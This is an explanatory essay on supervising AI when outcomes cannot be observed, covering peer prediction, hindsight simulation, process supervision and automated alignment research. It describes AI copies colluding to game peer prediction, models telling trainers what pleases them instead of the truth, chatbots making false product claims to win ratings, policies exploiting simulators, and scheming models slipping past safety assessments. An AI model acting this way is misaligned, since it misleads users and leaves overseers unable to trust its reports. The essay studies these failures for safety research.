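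More records of the same kind would only increase the forecaster's confidence in those figures. The bank needs either records in which holidays were assigned at random or records of the officers' reasons. Forecasts that people act on can also change the events they predict. A developer who doesn't want to turn forecasts directly into rewards can show human raters the predicted consequences instead.

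### Questions that never resolve

Nobody will ever learn the answers to some questions. For example, nobody can observe how a town would have fared without a bank's lending, so a claim that the lending harmed the town cannot be scored against an outcome. Researchers have proposed scoring answers to such questions against other answers.

Peer prediction scores a person by how well their report predicts somebody else's. Suppose two inspectors separately study the town. Before they start, harm is 50% likely, and each inspector reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. An inspector who finds harm should expect the other to find it with probability

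$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

The bank therefore treats a report of harm as a 68% forecast that the other inspector will report harm, and a report of no harm as a 32% forecast of the same event. It then gives the forecast a Brier score based on the other inspector's report. If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who finds harm expects a score of 0.218 for reporting it and 0.347 for reporting no harm. Lower scores are better, so the inspector does better by reporting honestly.

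However, if both inspectors report harm whatever they find, each scores 0.102, which is higher than they could score by reporting honestly. Human inspectors would have to arrange this, but two copies of one AI model might do it without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason the same way.

Reciprocal scoring applies the idea to groups. Two teams forecast the same distant event separately, and the score of team A is

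$$(f_A-m_B)^2$$

where $f_A$ is its forecast and $m_B$ is the median forecast of team B. If each team expects the other to study the evidence carefully, its best guess at the other's answer is its own honest estimate. This breaks down if the teams share a bias. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Two teams of superforecasters who both said 2.3% would have had perfect reciprocal scores. A team that privately thought 20% would have scored better by saying 2.3% too.

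A consistency check compares a forecaster's answers with one another. Lee and colleagues describe ten such checks by Paleka and colleagues. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and rewording a question must not change the answer. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second.

If a model's predictions break one of these rules, at least one prediction must be wrong, and we can know this before seeing any outcome. Suppose a model gives 30% to an event and 80% to its opposite. Replacing these with 25% and 75% lowers the combined Brier score by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But 90% and 10% would be just as consistent, so checking consistency doesn't show which pair is closer to the truth. A model that answered 50% to every yes/no question would satisfy all three rules above.

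Some evidence suggests that consistency helps in practice. Lee and colleagues report that the winner of one Metaculus contest for AI forecasters had its model consider related possibilities together, such as economic growth in neighbouring seasons. According to AISI, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model towards labels that predict one another well without contradictions, and it nearly matched models trained with ordinary supervision. In both cases somebody could check the answers, which is how the researchers knew the method worked. AISI wants to know whether the method extends to tasks such as advice on experiments, where feedback comes only after the experiment. AISI also notes that nobody knows whether consistency over any fixed set of questions guarantees consistency overall.

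### Answers that please the trainer

Christiano's argument about inaccessible information applies to all these checks. Suppose a model predicts checkable facts well, and its trainer starts asking about things nobody can check, rewarding answers that are plausible and fit together. The model might learn to report its best estimate, or it might learn to work out which answer the trainer will reward most and give that one.

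A model trained to predict outcomes could learn to answer honestly, or to give whatever answer it expects the trainer to score highest. The two policies give the same answers to checkable questions, because the truth earns the highest reward. When the trainer can't check the answer, the second policy scores at least as well as the honest one if the model is capable enough. The trainer scores answers using things it can observe, and the model can learn to predict those, including any consistency rules the trainer adds.

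If the bank asks whether its lending has harmed the town, a model that tries to give pleasing answers might predict that the managers will find "probably not" the most believable answer. It could assign a 5% probability to harm and 95% to no harm, give the same numbers however the managers reword the question, and agree with a second copy of itself. It would pass the consistency checks and do well under peer prediction and reciprocal scoring.

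Training a model on real events still leaves it unclear whether the model learns to predict the events or the labels assigned to them. *Future-as-Label* labels each question with the outcome that another language model infers from later news. Predicting the event and predicting that label earn the same reward unless the news is wrong or the labeling model misreads it. The two predictions could differ completely on a question that the news never settles.

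Christiano suspects that a model may even learn to give answers that please the trainer more easily than it learns to report its conclusions about the town. Reporting them requires translating the model's internal representation into words, and the trainer can't check the translation. Pleasing the trainer only requires predicting how the trainer will react, which the model can already do.

He sees some reasons for hope. A policy that works out the truth and then decides what to say does more computation than one that just reports the truth, but he doesn't know how to use that difference in training. Weak models may not understand their trainers well enough to please them, but he is reluctant to rely on a capable model lacking that understanding. He also considers having two models that can't communicate try to give the same account, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest one to agree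 on. This is close to peer prediction, and he thinks it is unlikely to work. He calls his argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that someone will find a solution that exploits a gap in it.

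## Judging advice by simulated consequences

Raters can judge advice better if they know how it turned out. The real result usually comes too late, so a developer can simulate one and show it to the rater before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*).

The method suits advice because the value of advice depends on what people do with it. Someone rating a chatbot right after a conversation has to guess how its suggestions will work out, and the chatbot's own words influence the guess. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a loan allows payment holidays, the customer may rate it highly and discover the mistake a year later. A model trained on such ratings learns to make the false claim. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people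 judging an unfinished sequence of steps mentally extend it to the outcome they expect, so they may prefer one sequence to another before either has earned any reward.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the total reward over $N$ steps after the conversation ends at time $k$:

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, the reward $r$ reflects the user's own preferences, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The user's state of mind after the conversation, $z$, affects what they do next, so the expected utility $EU(s,z)$ depends on both $z$ and the state of the world $s$.

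The foresight value averages this utility over what the user believes about the world:

$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)]$$

The belief $b$ depends on $z$, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. The hindsight value replaces the user's belief with that of the world model that simulates the outcome:

$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\,[EU(s,z)]$$

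The world model's belief $P^W$ depends on its own internal state $z^W$. If the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot's claims can't affect that belief.

Suppose a customer needs a loan that allows payment holidays. Such a loan is worth 1 to the customer, a loan without holidays is worth −1, and no loan is worth 0. Only 20% of loans of this type allow holidays, but the chatbot says this one does, so the customer is 90% sure that it does and takes it. The foresight value is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, while the hindsight value under an accurate world model is $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. If the chatbot had admitted its uncertainty, the customer would have refused the loan and both values would be 0. Training on foresight value therefore rewards the chatbot for making the unsupported claim, while training on hindsight value rewards it for admitting its uncertainty.

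### Training a shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the chatbot saw a table of three options with their prices and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The user had one essential requirement but couldn't see the features, so they had to ask about them. Sometimes the table left a feature unspecified, giving the chatbot a chance to invent an answer.

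The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and, after the conversation, chose one of the three options or none of them. A world model (the same 70B model in the main experiments) then simulated the result, such as whether the television had the resolution the user needed. The simulated user compared its experience with two advisers and picked the better one. Each task produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

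The researchers measured the user's true utility separately from satisfaction. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that lacked the essential feature scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a user who paid $1,807 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,475 would score 0.82. The researchers measured satisfaction with ratings from one to five, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

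The two main methods for training the advisers were proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO fits a reward model to the comparisons, then repeatedly generates and scores new replies. DPO adjusts the adviser directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. The table gives the results for the Llama-2 shopping adviser after PPO.

| What the simulated user knew when rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
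|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The conversation and some of the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The conversation and the full outcome | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Some of the outcome, simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the adviser was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. A final utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers chose something that lacked their essential feature, and that customers on average would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, this adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when all three had 4K. The adviser trained with partial hindsight told the customer that none was suitable.

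DPO produced a smaller gap between satisfaction and utility. With immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.95 and utility fell to −0.51, while partial hindsight again gave a utility of 0.18. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for the restaurant and course advisers, which used Llama-3.

The best average utility was 0.24. A perfect adviser would average about 0.7 if features were equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, since about 70% of conversations would then include a suitable option. Partial hindsight reached only 0.18, perhaps because it leaves out information the customer needs to judge the advice. In one printed conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 one did too. A customer who learned only that the $950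 model's racks were adjustable would have had no reason to complain.

In hindsight, we normally see only the result of the choice someone made. In a simulation, the developer can also work out what the other choices would have led to, so the method could in principle supply counterfactual outcomes as well as delayed ones.

### Tests with people and on other tasks

Liang and colleagues checked the results with 200 people, each of whom received one of ten shopping scenarios. Half consulted a Llama-3 adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half one trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose whether to buy something and rated the adviser from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the adviser again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

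The adviser trained on immediate feedback and the second adviser got nearly the same immediate rating, 3.74 and 3.69. After buyers learned the outcome, the first adviser's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on how many buyers returned their product, was 64% for the first adviser and 23% for the second. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The first adviser made false claims in 80% of scenarios, and the second made none.

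The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice, because the first ratings were nearly the same for both advisers. It is weaker evidence about delayed outcomes, because the researchers told participants what to want and revealed the result within minutes. The chatbots' replies were also written in advance, so the study covers only ten scenarios, however many people took part.

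The simulated users also matched people closely in a separate study of ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The 70B model preferred the same adviser as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But a perfect score on advisers would be fairly unsurprising even if the true rate of agreement were 80%.

Training on shopping also affected how truthful the models were on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test built to elicit false answers, scores rose after hindsight training and fell after training on immediate ratings. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented statements, Llama-3 scored 57% before training, 50% after immediate ratings and 58% after hindsight training. Most of the gap between the two kinds of training is therefore damage from immediate ratings. Hindsight training helped a little more on the dialogue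 part, raising the score from 58% to 62%.

### Does a wrong simulator do harm?

Liang and colleagues claim that the world model doesn't have to be accurate for hindsight to help, because its errors are independent of what the adviser writes, so the adviser has no incentive to distort them. They kept this claim in the version published in July 2026, where they say the result holds even if the simulated outcomes come from the adviser's own world model.

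*RLHS* (2025) tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2 simulate the outcomes of its own advice. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but was still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. This shows that a weaker simulator can be good enough for shopping, where the outcome depends on a few facts in a table. An early version of the paper describes the outcome shown to the user as "ground truth information", which makes the simulation close to looking up the answer, and nobody can look up a borrower's finances three years from now.

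The independence argument does rule out one way of cheating, because the adviser can't use the conversation to directly inflate the predictions of a world model that never sees it. But the adviser can still influence which option the user chooses, and some options will look better in the simulation than they are.

In the loan example, suppose the world model wrongly estimates that 40% of these loans allow holidays. Taking the loan then has a simulated value of −0.2, which is still worse than refusing it, so training still favours honesty. If the estimate is 60%, the simulated value is 0.2, and training favours any advice that persuades the customer to take the loan. The real value of taking the loan is −0.6 in both cases. The adviser did nothing to cause the error, but it does harm once it changes which decision looks best.

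*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this idea precise. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ in the real world and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A simulator that never reverses the real-world order of two policies must either give every policy the same value or rank all of them exactly as the real world does. Even limiting the adviser to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem doesn't show that the reversed policies differ by much, or that training will find them.

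### Longer training

More training gives the adviser more chances to find the options a simulator overrates. There is a hint of this in the shopping experiments, where PPO, which keeps generating and scoring new replies, led to lower utility than DPO when both used immediate ratings. With partial hindsight the two gave the same utility, so there was no sign that PPO was exploiting the simulator more. But a shopping adviser has few ways to exploit the simulator, because each user makes one choice from a short list.

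Longer conversations with simulated users give a model more opportunities to exploit flaws in the simulation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's mistakes, and that a model can learn to win their approval without doing the task. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user to one trained with a more varied user. The first agent did well in training, but its performance dropped more than the second's when a different language model played the user. More varied users therefore reduce overfitting, but they don't correct a mistake that every simulated user shares.

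*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests a more direct remedy, in which one program searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the simulator then learns to correct that error. For a three-year loan, though, measuring the real value takes three years, and each policy the search found would need its own measurement.

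*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a model that learned to write plans for historical settings, which a simulator then scored. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans, one successful and one not, and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It couldn't reliably tell, which they take as evidence that its strategies weren't simply tricks for getting high scores from the simulator. But training rewards whatever scores well, so it could favour plans that the simulator overrates even if the model can't identify them.

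### Longer horizons and unfamiliar advice

Liang and colleagues prove that showing raters more of the future brings their judgement closer to the true long-run utility. If rewards per step lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two advisers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With monthly steps and $\gamma=0.9$, the part beyond the horizon could be up to 48% of the largest possible difference with a six-month horizon, but only 2% with a 36-month horizon. This is a reason to run long simulations. But the proof concerns how much of the outcome raters see, and it assumes that what they see is accurate.

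Errors in a simulator usually accumulate. If each simulated month has a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, a six-month simulation has an 89% chance of avoiding such an error, but a 36-month simulation has only a 48% chance. A developer therefore has to either ignore later consequences or rely on simulated ones that may well be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, within which a simulator can avoid a weaker form of exploitation, but a developer would need some idea of the simulator's error to use this limit.

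A simulator may also lack data on the kind of failure that matters. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. They accurately predicted recordings that weren't used in training, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. The failed policies moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy did.

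Language models are trained on many accounts of failure, so a simulator built from a language model should predict bad loans better than these simulators predicted falls. It is more likely to fail when the advice itself changes the conditions being simulated. If a chatbot persuades a million customers to refinance in the same month, lenders may change their rates, and a simulation of one customer at a time would miss this.

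### Simulating effects on society

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to simulate the wider effects of following a model's advice. A language model reads a question and a draft answer, then lists events that following the answer could cause, events those could cause, and so on. It labels each event with its likelihood, its severity and whether it would happen within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when every new event is unlikely. The system then picks the most important events, identifies groups they would affect, such as small business owners, and estimates how each group would fare. The original model uses this feedback to revise its answer, and DPO can train it to give answers like the revised ones from the start.

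Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts they wrote that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer, and they report an improvement of more than 20%. They also compared the method with three other ways of improving a reply, such as choosing the best of several drafts. With Vicuna, an open model, their method won 92% to 95% of comparisons on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. On WildGuardMix, a broader safety test, it won 52% to 61% and lost 25% to 31%. With GPT-4o-mini as both adviser and simulator, it won at most 55% on WildGuardMix.

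The largest gains were on requests whose harm is obvious without a simulation. The prompt to each simulated group also asks for its concerns, so the feedback may have made answers more cautious without making them better informed. The comparisons measured only the answers, not whether any predicted events would happen, so they don't show that the simulations are accurate.

Sun and colleagues argue that the simulating model needn't share human values, because it only predicts events. But their simulator has to read the adviser's answer, which exposes it to persuasion. Hindsight simulation avoids this problem in the shopping task because the simulator needs to know only which television the customer bought. If the advice is a ten-page lending policy, the simulator has to read the policy, and an adviser trained on the results could learn to write policies that sound better to the simulator than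 they are.

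## Supervising the reasoning instead of the result

In process supervision, the trainer judges the steps a model took to reach its output and rewards the good ones, whatever happens afterwards. Unlike surrogates, forecasts and simulations, this requires no estimate of a missing result. On the day of a loan application, for example, a bank could check whether the model read the applicant's payslips correctly, added up existing debts and compared the loan payments with the applicant's income.

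### Splitting a long task into short ones

In Ought's 2022 essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people already trust many things without seeing the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Archaeologists are fairly confident about the age of the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment.

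The essay's main example is a review of scientific papers for someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer defines the question, including the kind of iron and the benefits the person hopes for, and then searches for papers. They check each study and keep it only if it addresses this question or a close one in similar people, is a randomised trial or a combined analysis of trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. The reviewer then summarises the remaining studies or, if there are none, broadens the question and searches again.

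Suppose the search finds 40 papers. Asking three questions about each paper gives 120 small judgements, and a supervisor can settle most of them in minutes by reading the methods section. The person's health would provide only one result, months later, and health varies for so many reasons that this result would be little evidence of the review's quality.

Ought calls this kind of splitting factored cognition. People demonstrate each short task or rate a model's attempts at it, and a model trains on those demonstrations and ratings. The system's designer can choose how to split a task, or a model can, since splitting a task is itself a short task that people can judge.

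Many systems would combine the two kinds of supervision. Ought imagines a business adviser that learns to propose decisions a human supervisor considers good before seeing the results. The adviser then uses a predictor of long-term results to choose among proposals that look equally good. A bank could use its default forecaster this way. The forecaster might still overrate an unusual loan, such as one with no payments due until the end, but it could pick that loan only if the officers had already found the reasoning for it sound.

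Stuhlmüller and Byun claim two advantages for process supervision. It would let AI help with long-range tasks, where outcome data is hard to gather. It would also be safer, because a system that never trains on outcomes has no outcome measure to game. Both claims depend on people judging short steps better than they judge finished answers. The safety claim also needs qualifying, because a model can learn to write steps that merely look good to the supervisor.

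Ought worries that developers will turn to outcome training anyway. A developer can take a system made of understandable parts and adjust them all together to raise one overall score, and this nearly always works. In the iron example, a developer might tune every part of the reviewer to please users. The part that used to answer "is this a randomised trial?" could then start answering yes for studies with reassuring findings, and nobody could rely on it any more. Ought adds that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which were replaced by systems trained end to end because those performed much better.

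Ought hopes that a process-based system could protect itself by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that made another part hard to understand. Ought concedes that this path is much narrower than the one leading to outcome training.

### Experiments on school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The most outcome-based version of the model learned only from solutions that reached the right answer, while the most process-based version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

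One study measured a model's final-answer error, the share of problems it got wrong, and its trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contained a mistake. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model worked out six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

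The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers then took either the most common answer or the answer from the solution a reward model chose. They trained some reward models on whether the final answer was right and others on people's labels for each step.

| Training of the model | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
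| Process | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcomes, through a reward model's scores | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Process and outcome supervision gave similar final answers, but process supervision produced much better reasoning. Outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of human-written text per problem, compared with hundreds for full solutions.

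The last row is surprising because reasoning improved a great deal although nobody had labelled any steps. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that models find it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. Training on final answers can improve reasoning in mathematics because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. They expect other domains to differ because, for example, manipulating users can raise reported satisfaction.

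The trace errors are also imprecise. Two people checked each solution, and the error in the first row is 7.9% counting only mistakes that both found, or 31.7% counting mistakes that either found. These annotators had a reference solution and were checking grade-school arithmetic, so people checking the reasoning behind a lending policy or a vaccine forecast would probably disagree more.

### A larger test with harder problems

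Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4 and MATH, a set of much harder problems. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model to predict the labels. The model's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which it gets by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps:

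$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

A ten-step solution scores 82% if every step looks 98% certain, but 25% if one of those steps instead looks only 30% certain.

The researchers had a fixed model write many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step-trained reward model chose the best one, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this beat the reward model trained on final answers by about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, the step-trained reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained one.

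The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions with different kinds of labels. The models trained with process supervision did better at every amount of data. The researchers argue that process supervision helps because it locates the first mistake, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so learning that another one failed provides little information.

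Lightman and colleagues' result looks inconsistent with the earlier tie between process and outcome supervision on final answers, but Uesato and colleagues, who found that tie, had labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues found that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better as the number of labels increases. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics.

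Lightman and colleagues never trained the solution-writing model on the reward model's scores, so their experiments don't show whether a model trained that way would exploit the reward model's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) cites findings that policies trained directly on the scores of step-level reward models exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. A step-level reward model is a learned model and makes errors, like the forecaster that overrated rare loans.

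### A proof that total results can be enough

Step-by-step labels are expensive, so Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether they are necessary. Their theorem concerns a log of past attempts that records only a total reward for each. A learner estimates the step rewards by finding those whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then uses the estimates as if somebody had scored every step.

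In an invented example, a bank's staff decide separately for each loan whether to check the documents thoroughly or quickly and whether to send reminders. Loans with a thorough check earn 5 on average with reminders and 4 without. Loans with a quick check earn 3 with reminders and 2 without. The bank can work out that a thorough check adds 2 and reminders add 1, although nobody scored either choice.

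For an attempt with $H$ steps, a log of $n$ attempts and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, Jia and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated value $\hat J(\pi)$ of a new policy differs from the true value $J(\pi)$ by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy would take some action in some situation and how often the old policy did. Doubling the number of steps can require eight times as much data to keep the error the same. This requirement grows far more slowly than the weights in off-policy evaluation, which multiply with every step. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage process supervision shows in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

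The proof has four main assumptions:

- the learner sees the total reward of every logged attempt
- the total is a sum of step rewards, and each step's reward and what follows depend only on the current situation and action
- the true reward function is among the candidates
- the log covers whatever the new policy would do

The coverage assumption is hard to meet for the language models that motivated the work. The situation before each word includes every earlier word, so once two solutions differ, they never reach the same situation again. The log must therefore cover whole solutions, and $C$ can grow exponentially with their length. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that generate text one token at a time.

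They also analyse a way to label steps using outcomes. A program restarts the model from a given step many times and records how often the model succeeds. The step's reward is its advantage, the amount by which it raises the expected result above the average from that position. They prove that training on the exact advantages of any policy leads to the best policy. Training on the expected result can fail because adding up expected results counts the same eventual success at every step, whereas the sum of the advantages differs from the true total only by a constant.

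The bank learns the total reward of a three-year loan after three years, and it cannot restart a borrower from month four. The theorem narrows the gap between supervising the reasoning and supervising the result only where someone has already seen the outcomes.

### Where the standard for a good step comes from

The experiments on process supervision also relied on known outcomes. Lightman and colleagues selected most of the solutions for labelling because they were convincing but had wrong final answers. They also gave the labellers the right answers and graded the reward models on final answers. The experiments show that feedback on steps helps when people can recognise a good step and check their judgement against a known answer. They do not show what happens when people can do neither.

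Later methods depend on outcomes even more. Math-Shepherd labels steps without human labellers by having a model continue from each step several times and grading the step by how often the final answer is right. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a version with eight continuations per step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, unlike in mathematics, it is not clear-cut whether a single action by an agent in the world was correct, and the trainer has to estimate this from the eventual outcome. The paper proposes having a program check each step against a declared form. Such a check could confirm that the step for reading a payslip returned a positive amount of money, but not that the applicant earns that amount.

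Some standards for judging a step rest on logic, so they can be applied without observing an outcome. If a review concludes that all its studies were randomised when one was not, anyone can see the mistake. Most professional standards rest partly on logic and partly on past outcomes. A careful reader prefers randomised trials partly for a mathematical reason, since chance assignment balances differences nobody recorded, and partly because trials have overturned many findings from ordinary records. Likewise, engineers could trust the modules of Ought's telescope because people had seen similar parts and materials behave as expected.

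Process supervision can apply lessons from past outcomes to a task whose own outcome is missing, but it fails when the new task differs from the old ones in a way that matters. Suppose a bank's loan officers mark down the reasoning behind any approval where payments exceed 40% of income, a limit they learned from thousands of finished loans to people with regular salaries. A model that applies the limit to self-employed drivers, whose income halves every winter, would get full marks on every step, even though many of the drivers might default.

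Correct steps can also lead to a wrong answer, because a supervisor who checks each step may not notice that one is missing. If journals rarely publish trials in which iron had no effect, the reviewer in Ought's example could answer all 120 questions correctly and still overestimate iron's benefit.

Uesato and colleagues caution that people can supervise only a process they understand. A developer can train a program to design computer chips by measuring the chips' power use and area, but judging individual design steps takes detailed expert knowledge. They also caution that the reasoning a model writes down may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer, which happens mostly inside the network. They think this matters most where a model might deceive its supervisors.

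### Results that are unsafe to observe

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, may be the hardest case for any kind of feedback. Many researchers hope AI systems will do much of this work. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the difficulty in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team about tasks that are "unsafe to verify".

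The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test of whether it works, but the patients may die. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody, but a drug that works in a dish can fail in people.

This trade-off is fairly mild in research that makes AI more capable. A company that wants an AI to make money could reward it for the value of a simulated trading account, then of a real one, and then of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but even the last could go wrong a few times without ending the experiment. Vague tasks also get feedback from results. A research idea is hard to grade on its own, but a good one eventually raises a benchmark score.

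The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the model. The safe substitutes are weak, since rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators trains a system to produce research that looks good, whether or not it is sound. The note leaves open whether any alignment tasks offer feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. The answer depends partly on how much we can learn about far more capable models from experiments on present ones.

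A reader of the note suggested splitting the problem much as Ought would, with a different specialist vouching for each step, such as a mathematician for the proofs and engineers for the software. But the reader "wouldn't bet the world on" this approach.

### Why errors could go unseen

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), also at AISI, develop the problem into a longer argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, the plan could fail because of unnoticed mistakes in the assessment.

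Some tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while others are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture contain one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Two examples are deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one, and combining many such experiments into one estimate.

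Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more hidden errors from AI researchers than from human ones. The most general is the effect of training. Suppose an AI's draft report contains ten errors, of which reviewers would catch eight. A model that learns from their corrections stops making those eight. The reviewers now find nothing wrong, but two errors remain. The report has improved, but the reviewers will trust it more than they should, because training has removed the errors that would have made them suspicious.

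AI systems may also make mistakes no person would make, and reviewers don't think to look for those. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and the agents' arguments may eventually rest on concepts that no human reviewer can understand.

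The remaining reason is that errors can be correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model isn't scheming. Each would always clear an honest model, but would also clear a scheming one 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear a scheming model is $0.3^{10}$, so a reviewer who started at 50% should now put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 170,000. But suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every paper would clear the model if the theory were wrong. The estimate should then be about 1 in 21. The papers' conclusions are the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to know how their assumptions overlap to get the right number. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too.

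Fuzzy questions are a direct challenge to factored cognition because some remain even after a safety assessment is split into parts. Experts may disagree, for example, about how relevant one experiment is. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this holds for alignment research. They also point out that existing methods for supervising by parts have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

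Science has often recovered from bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to give it up. Such corrections depend on being able to try again, which may not be possible with AI, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

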